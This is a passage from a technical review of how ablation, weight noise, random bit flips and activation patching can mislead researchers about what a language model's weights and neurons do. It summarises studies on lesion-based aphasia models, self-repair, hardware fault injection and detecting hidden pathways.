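Other findings hold when the replacement changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating one group of attention heads returned it to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the value from a matched prompt. General damage would be unlikely to produce correct sums, and three different replacements are unlikely to mislead in the same way. Zephyr's poems are also coherent, but Hu and colleagues report them only for extreme values. In a model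 of protein sequences, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that the choice among four kinds of altered input affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

Li and Subramani used zeroing for their main experiments, then repeated them with means and reached the same conclusions. For whole components, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, and this result therefore doesn't depend on the value zero. They also tested individual neurons, here the numbers that enter the Down matrix. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons. With the other method, the difference was 26.8 points. So the neurons were much more specific to a task than the components were.

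But the neurons were far less consistent across examples than components were. Of the neurons that mattered for a single example, typically about 4% also mattered for at least half of the examples of the same task. For components, the figure was 89% or 78%, depending on the method. A weight is a smaller unit than a neuron, so its importance may vary even more between texts. That would be a problem for a screen that tests each block on a single prompt, whatever replacement it uses.

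### Noise and zeroing in models of aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often after a stroke. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and asked it to name the pictures in a standard clinical test. They sorted its answers into seven categories, including correct, related in meaning ("moth" for "butterfly"), related in sound, and not a word. For each patient, they looked for a damaged model with similar counts.

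Each lesion targeted between 10% and 100% of the residual stream's 5,120 coordinates and altered all the weights in one layer that read from or write to those coordinates. The main method was the random noise described earlier, which replaces each weight w with w × (1 + ε), where ε has standard deviation σ. A supplement compares this method with two others on 81 patients.

| | Noise | "Ablation" | "Zero" |
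|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Patients matched in at least six categories | 99.9% | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Patients matched in all seven | 64.3% | 44.9% | 35.5% |
| Coefficient of variation between seeds | 5.3% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

Noise had the lowest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), so it gave the most stable results as well as the best fit. Yang and colleagues think this is because noise distorts what a weight contributes without removing it entirely, whereas zeroing can remove something critical or redundant, depending on which coordinates the seed selects. Massive activations might account for some of the instability, since a random selection may or may not include their coordinates. The team could check this by comparing the coordinates selected by the best and worst seeds.

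Noise should preserve more of the signal than zeroing does. If ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the edited weight w(1 + ε) still equals w on average. When all the weights behind an output are noisy and their terms vary independently around zero, the added noise is typically about σ times as large as the original output. The original signal then makes up 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance, which is half at σ = 1 and a fifth at σ = 2. Zeroing the same weights leaves no signal from that layer.

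The comparison itself is less convincing, because "ablation" and "zero" both set the selected weights to zero and, according to the supplement, differ mainly in implementation. If so, the gap between 9.5% and 23.6% must come from the seeds or some undocumented detail, and it is larger than the gap between noise and "ablation". Noise also had more chances to match each patient, because it was tried at 11 levels for each of 400 combinations of layer and proportion. Zeroing has no level to vary, although the runs may have drawn new coordinates each time.

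In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues searched 200,000 damaged models (4,000 settings with 50 seeds each) for matches to 278 patients. They found at least one model that matched in six or more categories for 97.8% of the patients. To see how much of this was luck, they drew only five settings at random and used them for all the patients. These matched 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% of artificial profiles in which each category's count had been drawn separately. The damaged models therefore combine errors somewhat as patients do, but much of the success came from having so many models to choose from.

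A match also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. Zeroing matched most of the same 81 patients as noise did, so very different edits can produce the same profile. Yang and colleagues say that similar outputs do not imply similar mechanisms, and they do not claim that their lesions resemble a patient's brain damage.

In a follow-up study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared errors picture by picture, because a model can make the right number of errors on the wrong pictures. The study covered 88 patients and eight categories of error. In six categories, the pictures that caused trouble for patients tended to cause trouble for the model too, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were not significant for errors related in sound (0.11) or invented words unrelated to the target (0.08). LLaVA lacks the step in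 which people assemble a word from its sounds. Excluding failures to respond, the most common kind of error among patients on a given picture never matched the model's.

The same reasoning applies to phenotypes. If saturating a block makes a model confuse two words, that does not show that the block normally keeps them apart. Noise imitates patients better than zeroing does, but it is not necessarily a better way to find out what a weight does.

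### Parts that make up for a removed part

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant because other parts compensate for its removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require other parts to react to the damage.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting it to any value v corresponds to a "dose" of

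λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint between its value and the partner's, and −1 when it takes the partner's value. With zero, mean and resample ablation, the dose depends on the data and varies from statement to statement. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but the dose reached an absolute value of 5.1 for some pairs because the neuron's two values were close together. Resampling gave a dose of 1 or −1 with roughly equal probability.

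Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. Many opposed the verdict in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the main neuron's signal did. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

E = own + γλ

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond −1.

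Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds to the neuron by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron's signal loses the 5 but also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. That drop correctly measures the effect of removing the signal, but it underestimates the neuron's direct contribution of 5.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar release in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the researchers removed, one by one, ten attention heads that retrieve information from the text, other heads almost stopped suppressing copied words, and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct input from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this increase, so the backup must depend partly on a less direct route. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task at a single token, and they do not rule out parts that start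 working only after an ablation. Such a part would be a hidden pathway, which their straight line would not describe.

Self-repair may have hidden the importance of some blocks when Hu and colleagues set them to zero, but it is unlikely to explain why those edits almost never changed the text. In the true-or-false task, reversing the main neurons still removed more than half of the effect after all compensation, so self-repair was far from complete. A simpler explanation is that each block supplies few of the terms being summed. A block in a Q matrix of Llama2-7b, for instance, supplies only 64 of the 4,096 terms in each of 64 sums. Zeroing several blocks together would help to distinguish between these explanations, because compensation should become less effective as more blocks are zeroed.

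### Where saturation belongs

The dose formula also works for a single weight's term in a sum. The next table uses the invented weight of 0.02 from the first section. The activation it multiplies is 0.8 on the current input, 0.3 on the partner input and 0.5 on average. The extreme value is 1.5, and the noise has ε = 1.1, a typical draw at σ = 1.1.

| Treatment | Dose on the current input | Dose on the partner | Average |
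|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Zero | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Weight noise | 4.5 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| Saturation | 238 | −88 | 75 |

The average column shows how much of the difference between the two inputs is left. It is 0 for any constant replacement, including the optimal one, because a constant erases the difference. When an edit changes the weight itself, the average is the new weight divided by the old one. Saturation therefore multiplies the difference by 75, and the two separate doses show that it also pushes both inputs far outside the range from −1 to 1.

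A dose of 238 does not necessarily disturb the whole model severely. The weight normally contributes only 0.016 here, so even a dose this large adds just 1.2 to one output. The dose measures how far the edit takes the weight outside its normal range. Ahmad and colleagues found that the linear relationship between dose and effect failed beyond −1, and they tested nothing past −7, so one can't infer the effect at 1 from the effect at 238.

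Saturation thus gives the rest of the model more misleading input than zeroing does, although it removes no information from the weight's own term. Weight noise is the most similar of these methods because it also rescales a weight, but the aphasia studies usually changed weights by one or two times their own size rather than 75 times.

None of the comparisons described here applied all the methods to the same weights. Hu and colleagues tried zero and both extremes on the same blocks, while Yang and colleagues tried noise and zeroing on the same kinds of units. Neither team tested means, resampled values or optimal constants. Applying seven treatments (zero, mean, resampled, optimal, noise, maximum and minimum) to the 421 severe blocks of Llama2-7b and to 421 random ones would take about 5,900 edited models, or 0.2% of the number in the original screen, plus the time to fit the optimal constants.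 The means would have to be computed separately for the first token, where the massive activations are. If saturation and the optimal constants ranked the blocks in a similar order, saturation could serve as a quick first pass for finding weights that matter. Otherwise, saturation maps would be a poor guide even for choosing which weights to examine.

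## Random bit flips in single weights

Unlike the comparisons of replacements, hardware-reliability research includes large experiments that change exactly one weight. Radiation, electrical interference and ageing chips occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers simulate these faults by flipping bits in a model's weights or activations, then score the model's answers. Some flips turn a small weight into an enormous one, which is a more extreme form of saturation.

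### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Computers store most weights in a binary version of scientific notation. In the 16-bit format float16, a number has one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The float16 number nearest to 0.02 has E = 9 and F = 287. In binary, 9 is 01001. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11001, which is 25, so the weight becomes 2^10 × (1 + 287/1024) = 1,311. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits and subtracts 127 instead of 15. In that format 0.02 has E = 121. Flipping the first exponent bit changes E to 249, and the weight becomes about 7 × 10^36.

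| Flipped bit | 0.02 becomes, in float16 | 0.02 becomes, in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| First exponent bit | 1,311 | 7 × 10^36 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00008 | 10^−21 |
| Last exponent bit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First fraction bit | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.01999 | 0.0201 |

Only flipping the first exponent bit takes this weight above 0.32, so a random flip is usually mild. Flipping the second exponent bit almost zeroes the weight.

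A matrix's maximum is a trained weight, so it is much smaller than 1,311. In the earlier example, where the activation is 0.8 and the maximum is 1.5, the weight's term rises from 0.016 to 1.2 when the weight is set to the maximum, and to 1,049 after the float16 flip. If the weight is in a Down matrix, its term is added directly to the residual stream. For a stream of length 64, normalisation then shrinks the rest of the stream by about 94% after the flip, compared with about 0.02% when the weight is set to the maximum.

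In bfloat16, the sum of squares in the normalisation would overflow to infinity, and dividing by infinity would turn the whole vector into zeros. Because the weight acts at every token, a Llama-style model would then give every word in its vocabulary the same score, whatever the prompt.

Many deployed models store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale. Flipping the top bit of such an integer turns 2 into −126 and −2 into 126. A small weight therefore jumps almost to the extreme of the opposite sign but stays roughly within the range of the trained weights. This is very similar to saturating a single weight, which Hu and colleagues did not try.

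### Weight faults and activation faults

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduced a fault-injection tool called LLMFI and used it on three models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma-7B. The thirteen tasks were nine multiple-choice tests, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems. Numbers were in float16, and each trial flipped one bit at a random place in either a stored weight or an activation. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not change an answer, unlike in the mutagenesis screen.

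The flips occurred while the model read the prompt, when it produced the first token of its answer, or when it produced a random later token. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Tasks and fault | Reading the prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, weight | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Multiple choice, activation | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
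| Maths and programming, weight | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Maths and programming, activation | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Averaged over the three models, weight faults lowered scores most on a programming test, by 5.0 points, and activation faults lowered them most on yes-or-no questions, by 4.2 points.

These averages probably combine many harmless flips with a few disastrous ones. In Phi, flipping one bit in a weight while the model processed the prompt lowered the average score across all tasks from 65.5% to 64.0%. Two flips in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%, more than doubling the drop. This is roughly what to expect if most of the harm comes from one bit in sixteen, because two flips are twice as likely as one to hit that bit.

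Huang and colleagues report results by bit position only for activation faults. When they flipped the first exponent bit, Phi scored 62.8% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 80.5% to 92.9% for the other bits. The intact model scored 84.0%, well below the top of that range, so they may have used a different set of questions. Small differences between the other bits therefore mean little.

The best evidence on how a flipped bit's position affects the damage to weights comes from *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), in which Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults into weights and activations. Each weight fault flipped two bits of one weight, because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. Flipping the first exponent bit again caused the most errors. Flips confined to the fraction bits never produced repeated or meaningless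 text.

Weight faults clearly harmed the bfloat16 version of Qwen2.5-7B but hardly affected the 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Converting a model to 8 bits barely changes what its weights do, so the difference must come from the size of the error a fault causes.

Weight faults also spread differently from activation faults, because a changed weight alters one output coordinate at every token, while a changed activation at first affects only one token. Sun, Coalson and colleagues traced an example of each. The weight fault spread through a column of the matrix's output and then the entire output of the next layer, while the activation fault stayed in one row until normalisation masked it. On school maths problems, weight faults led to repeated or meaningless text in 13.28% of outputs, compared with 0.89% to 1.21% for activation faults.

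The harm a weight fault does depends on when it occurs, so harm is a poor measure of the weight's function. On multiple-choice questions, a fault lowered the score by 1.1 points if it was present while the model read the prompt, but had no effect if it occurred after the model had given its answer. The weight has the same function at both stages, but only the early fault can change the answer, because it corrupts the keys and values that the model stores for the whole prompt.

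The results by layer and matrix come from activation faults alone, so we can't use them to rank weights. On school science questions, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 layers and about 80.3% with one in the last three. Huang and colleagues think later layers partly correct earlier errors. This pattern may not hold generally. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in a graphics processor's registers and found that the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B was the most vulnerable.

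Within the last layer, activation faults did the most damage in the output of Down and the least in the outputs of Gate and Up. Huang and colleagues think this is because Gate and Up expand a vector, which dilutes an error, while Down compresses it. But another possible explanation is that Down, unlike Gate and Up, writes directly into the residual stream. The O matrix could help separate the two explanations, because it also writes into the stream but doesn't compress the vector.

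One result does reflect normal use. Some models divide their feed-forward blocks into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token. On the science questions, weight faults that occurred while the model read the prompt lowered the score of such a version of Phi by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. Huang and colleagues explain that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active, so many faults hit weights that the model was not using. The lack of an effect can therefore indicate that a weight was not in use, though it may also mean only that the flip barely changed the weight.

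### Single bits that ruin a model

Averages over random flips can hide rare weights that are far more dangerous than the rest. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for such cases in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, with 8-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each bit with probability 0.0003, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity usually stayed near its normal value of 25, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

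Liu and Chen then narrowed down the flips in some of the failed trials and replayed them one at a time. Some of the collapses came from just one flipped bit, which they call a single point of failure. Flipping one such bit raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480.

The failure rate roughly indicates how rare these bits are. If each failure came from a single fatal bit, there would be about −ln(1 − 0.052)/0.0003, or 180, such bits out of 680 million. Llama-2-7B failed in only one of 1,000 trials, even though each trial flipped about 15.5 million bits. That would imply about three fatal bits out of 52 billion, but an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain.

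About an eighth of the flips hit the top bit, so each Llama trial pushed nearly two million weights far toward the opposite extreme. Saturating weights one at a time and recording only collapses would therefore identify very few weights. Smaller changes in the output, such as one different word, could still be common.

The fatal weights that Liu and Chen checked all multiply unusually large inputs, as the algebra of saturation predicts. In OPT-125M, the input reached about 6, while most of its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Its peak size ranked second among the 768 inputs to the same matrix. The inputs in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B ranked first of 4,096 and first of 3,584.

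The Llama case may also settle a discrepancy in the mutagenesis screen. The fatal weight is in the V matrix of layer 1. Hu and colleagues give that matrix's sensitive column as 22 in their text but as 23 in a figure legend. The matrix's largest input is in column 23. If the legend is right, the sensitive column in this early layer also coincides with a large input, though not one of the massive activations that appear in later layers.

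Liu and Chen's remedy is the best test of whether these weights are fatal because of their function. They rotated the inputs X of each layer by a matrix Q and rotated the weights W to match:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), where QQᵀ = I

The layer gives the same output as before, apart from rounding, but the rotation Q spreads each large input over many coordinates. With the rotation, none of four models failed in 1,000 trials each. Llama-2-7B's perplexity never rose above 6.36, compared with 5.18 for the intact model and a worst case of 934 without the rotation. Reproducing the original fatal error in the rotated Llama model took 12,197 bit changes instead of one.

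The fatal weakness therefore depended on the coordinates in which the layer was stored. Because the same computation can run without any such weak point, the collapse is not evidence that the original weight had a special function. The rotation does not rule out a special function either, since it replaced the original weight with mixtures of many weights.

Older work on image classifiers suggests the same. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) estimated that, in each of 19 networks, between 40% and 99% of the parameters had a bit whose flip would cut accuracy by more than a tenth. In most of the networks, the share was about half. It is more plausible that almost any weight can do harm if it becomes large enough than that about half the weights in a typical network are individually important.

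### Which abilities fail, and what engineers do with the results

A flip that damages one ability and spares the others may not reveal the weight's normal function, because some abilities are more fragile than others whatever the damage. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding noise, zeroing weights and removing layers. On 16 short-answer tasks, abilities failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Tasks failed earlier when the intact model only slightly preferred the right answer or had to write more, and facts with rare answers disappeared before facts with common ones.

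If a weight edit made a model forget an obscure capital city but left simple choices intact, this might only reflect the order in which abilities fail under general damage. Wang and Bagci did not edit single weights, and the order did not hold for long answers, so the edit could still have a selective effect. Showing that it does would require comparing it with equally severe damage elsewhere in the network, the same control that removal experiments need.

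The form of the altered output can also mislead. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* that some single flips made one string, such as a line break or the letter "A", the most common answer to many different questions. A constant push toward one token, as with Zephyr's "staring", is a simpler explanation than that those weights normally store the letter "A".

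Reliability researchers use their results to decide what to protect, and don't assign functions to weights. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes an error-correction scheme motivated by the danger of exponent errors, and Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, also protect the exponent bits. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) argues for protecting sensitive layers more than resilient ones. Huang and colleagues propose checking the arithmetic only in matrices that compress a vector or keep its length, such as Down and O. They estimate this would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering less than a third of the matrix arithmetic. Engineers can choose which matrices to protect if they know where an error would spread, even if they don't know what any weight normally does.

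## Interventions that activate pathways unused on normal inputs

An edit can change a model's answer by activating a unit, a direction or a group of units that is inactive on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A change in behavior produced this way shows what the network can be made to do, which may have little to do with how it normally works.

The main studies of hidden pathways replaced or shifted a model's activations at one point and examined its output. They did not change weights, so their results apply to weights set to extreme values only by inference.

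### Why patched states leave the natural distribution

Activation patching replaces part of a model's state on one input with the corresponding part from another input. In the disc example from the first section, with a radius of 1, patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 from the centre. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, patching between a random pair of them gives a state outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9%.

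Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape the set of natural states might have, some patches produce states outside it. If patching never leaves a set, the set must contain every combination of values that its coordinates take separately, because any such combination can be built by starting from a state with the right first value and patching in the others one at a time. If the set also has no holes or dents, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Activations in trained networks are correlated and don't fill a box, so some patches must produce unnatural states. The proof does not show how often this happens or how far the patched states lie outside the natural set.

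They also measured the effect of three common methods on Llama-family models. The first adds the average difference between two classes of input, and the second replaces a state with an approximate reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction in activation space so that swapping states along it changes the answer in the intended way. All three moved states away from the natural distribution by more than the natural baseline.

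### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Moving activations outside their natural distribution doesn't affect many claims if the change has no effect on later layers. A weight matrix W may cancel the change v, so that Wv = 0, or later layers may use only part of what changed. For instance, if they use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 7 doesn't affect the output, even if the resulting combination of values never occurs naturally.

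Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, and they give a small network as an example. It has four inputs (a, b, c, d) and three hidden units, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network answers "A" if the score is above zero. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B state changes the network's answer to "A", as expected.

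| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first shifted state gets its score entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answers would count both shifts as the same kind of success.

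Grant and colleagues show that projecting the shifted state back onto the region between the natural A states removes the first success. It also removes the second, even though the second used only unit 1, at exactly the value it has on a natural A. Both shifted states project to the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero and so doesn't count as an A in this network. Limiting each hidden unit to its natural range separates the two cases better, because it returns unit 3 to zero and leaves unit 1 at 0.25.

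An intervention can also have no effect in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues add to the network a number v that depends on context and can produce a third answer, C. After the first shift, the network answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With the weights they give, natural inputs produce C only when v exceeds 1.25. Likewise, if an edit that Hu and colleagues called silent has no effect on one prompt, it may still change the model's behaviour on others.

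A further example involves two inputs that always cancel:

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, with h₁ = h₂ on all natural inputs

The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The sign flips because the patch stops the h₁ and h₂ terms from cancelling, but the result looks as if h₂ determined the sign. Setting the weight on h₂ to zero also breaks the cancellation and raises y to 2 for both states, so even a mild edit makes the network look dependent on a pair of terms that normally add up to zero. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

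### The dispute over dormant pathways

This possibility had already led to a dispute about patching along a trained direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that such patching can give the intended answer by combining two unrelated directions. One is "disconnected", meaning that it differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other is "dormant", meaning that it could change the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

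Their smallest example turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

On normal inputs, only h₃ affects the output. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged. This happens because the two inputs differ in h₁, which the output ignores, and the patch uses that difference to make h₂ nonzero, which never happens on normal inputs.

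Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the name that appeared only once. They trained directions with DAS to transfer information about the order of the names, and tested them on sentences with different names and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% it reverses.

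| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of a feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part Down ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after that block | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

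The direction in the feed-forward block lost most of its effect without the part that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the block's entire activation slightly strengthened the correct preference, so the block does not normally transmit the information that the trained direction seemed to hold. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

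Makelov and colleagues extended the argument to weights through ROME, a method that changes a fact in a model by adding a rank-one matrix to Down. Other researchers had noticed that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that Down ignores, the edits almost entirely stopped working, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means complete success. A weight edit can therefore succeed by creating a route through a layer unrelated to the fact. The push from a saturated block also has rank one, but nobody has chosen its direction to produce a particular answer.

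Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these results reflect the geometry of distributed representations. In their view, natural differences between inputs usually include a component that has no effect on the next matrix's output, so finding one is not a sign of a fault.

Wu and colleagues also applied the test to h₃ in the small example, the one direction that everyone agrees is faithful. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the correct answer. But the result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. This removes the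 discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would increase it. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. Because the output in this example is a single number, only one direction can affect it, and the test cannot distinguish faithful directions from misleading ones. The test can be informative in GPT-2, whose feed-forward blocks write to 768 coordinates.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Only 4.2% of answers changed, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that the measure of preference can fall by half when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025, with no change in behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one of them may shift the preference without changing the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such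 as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply mean "give the other answer" and need not generalise.

Patching the whole block still gives good evidence that the block does not normally do what the trained direction suggested. But two tasks, one of them weakly designed, could not show how often interventions go wrong in this way.

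### Planting pathways in four models

Testing a detector requires knowing which interventions used a hidden pathway. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (not the Liu and Chen who studied fatal bits) built switchable pathways into GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their September 2026 study, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

The models had to choose between two words. In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are", not "is". In the gender task, "The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he", not "she". The researchers measured the difference between the two words' scores, here called the margin. An intervention succeeded if it made the model choose the word that fits a different prompt, such as "she" for a prompt about a queen.

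Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a later feed-forward block and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt, by between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations. The unit therefore outputs zero on all natural prompts, and the model's decisions on them stay the same. If an intervention pushes x past the threshold by one standard deviation, the unit changes the margin by about 3. Each configuration had 24 such units. Half could respond when an intervention overshot a direction in which states normally vary a lot, and half only in directions where they hardly vary.

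Liu and Chen planted the pathways in four ways. They added new silent units, sent the extra signal into one existing neuron, spread it over 64 neurons, or spread it over 128 neurons while keeping each within its usual range, so that only the combination was unnatural. To tell whether an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back.

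### Distance from natural states

Earlier work used the distance between an altered state and the nearest natural states as a warning sign. Liu and Chen evaluated this and other measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success achieved through the wrong mechanism scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task and pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Limiting neurons to natural ranges | Projecting onto nearby natural states first |
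|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, neurons out of range | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, all neurons in range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, neurons out of range | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Agreement, all neurons in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The ranges cover the four models. On the gender task, distance scored below chance for every model and every type of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter the decision, while genuine success often needs a larger one. Their design makes this more likely because it sets the thresholds just beyond the natural maximum. Real hidden pathways might need a larger change.

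Distance is also more useful when the analysis includes failed interventions. On the gender task, it then identified the interventions dominated by out-of-range pathways with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. A large distance therefore makes such pathways more likely to be involved, but it doesn't help to decide which successful interventions to trust.

### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution test

The columns on limiting neurons describe Liu and Chen's test, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It works on the same principle as returning unit 3 to zero in the small network, and it doesn't require knowing where the hidden pathways are.

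1. Run the model on many natural prompts and group them by the answer it gives. For each neuron in the later feed-forward blocks, record the range between the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles at the final token, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the intervention and record the answer and the margin.
3. Run the intervention again, this time forcing every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
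4. Divide the loss of margin by the typical natural margin:

HPC = max(0, sign(M)·(M − M′)) / median natural |M|

M is the margin after the intervention, and M′ is the margin with the limits in place. Suppose a model's normal margin is 4 points in favor of its answer. An intervention changes this to 5 points in favor of the other answer, and the limits reduce that to 1. The HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the abnormal activity contributed 4 points toward the other answer, as much as the model's normal margin.

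A change that doesn't affect neurons in later layers has an HPC of zero. In a small synthetic network, distance measures set to catch 90% of pernicious changes also flagged 93% to 100% of these harmless ones, while HPC flagged none.

The test did well whenever some neuron left its range, with an AUROC of at least 0.82. Some of this success comes from the design itself, because the new silent units have a natural range of exactly zero, and limiting them to that range is almost the same as switching off the pathway. Liu and Chen treat this design only as a sanity check. A stricter version that silenced only rarely active neurons scored 0.51 to 0.77 when the pathway used existing neurons.

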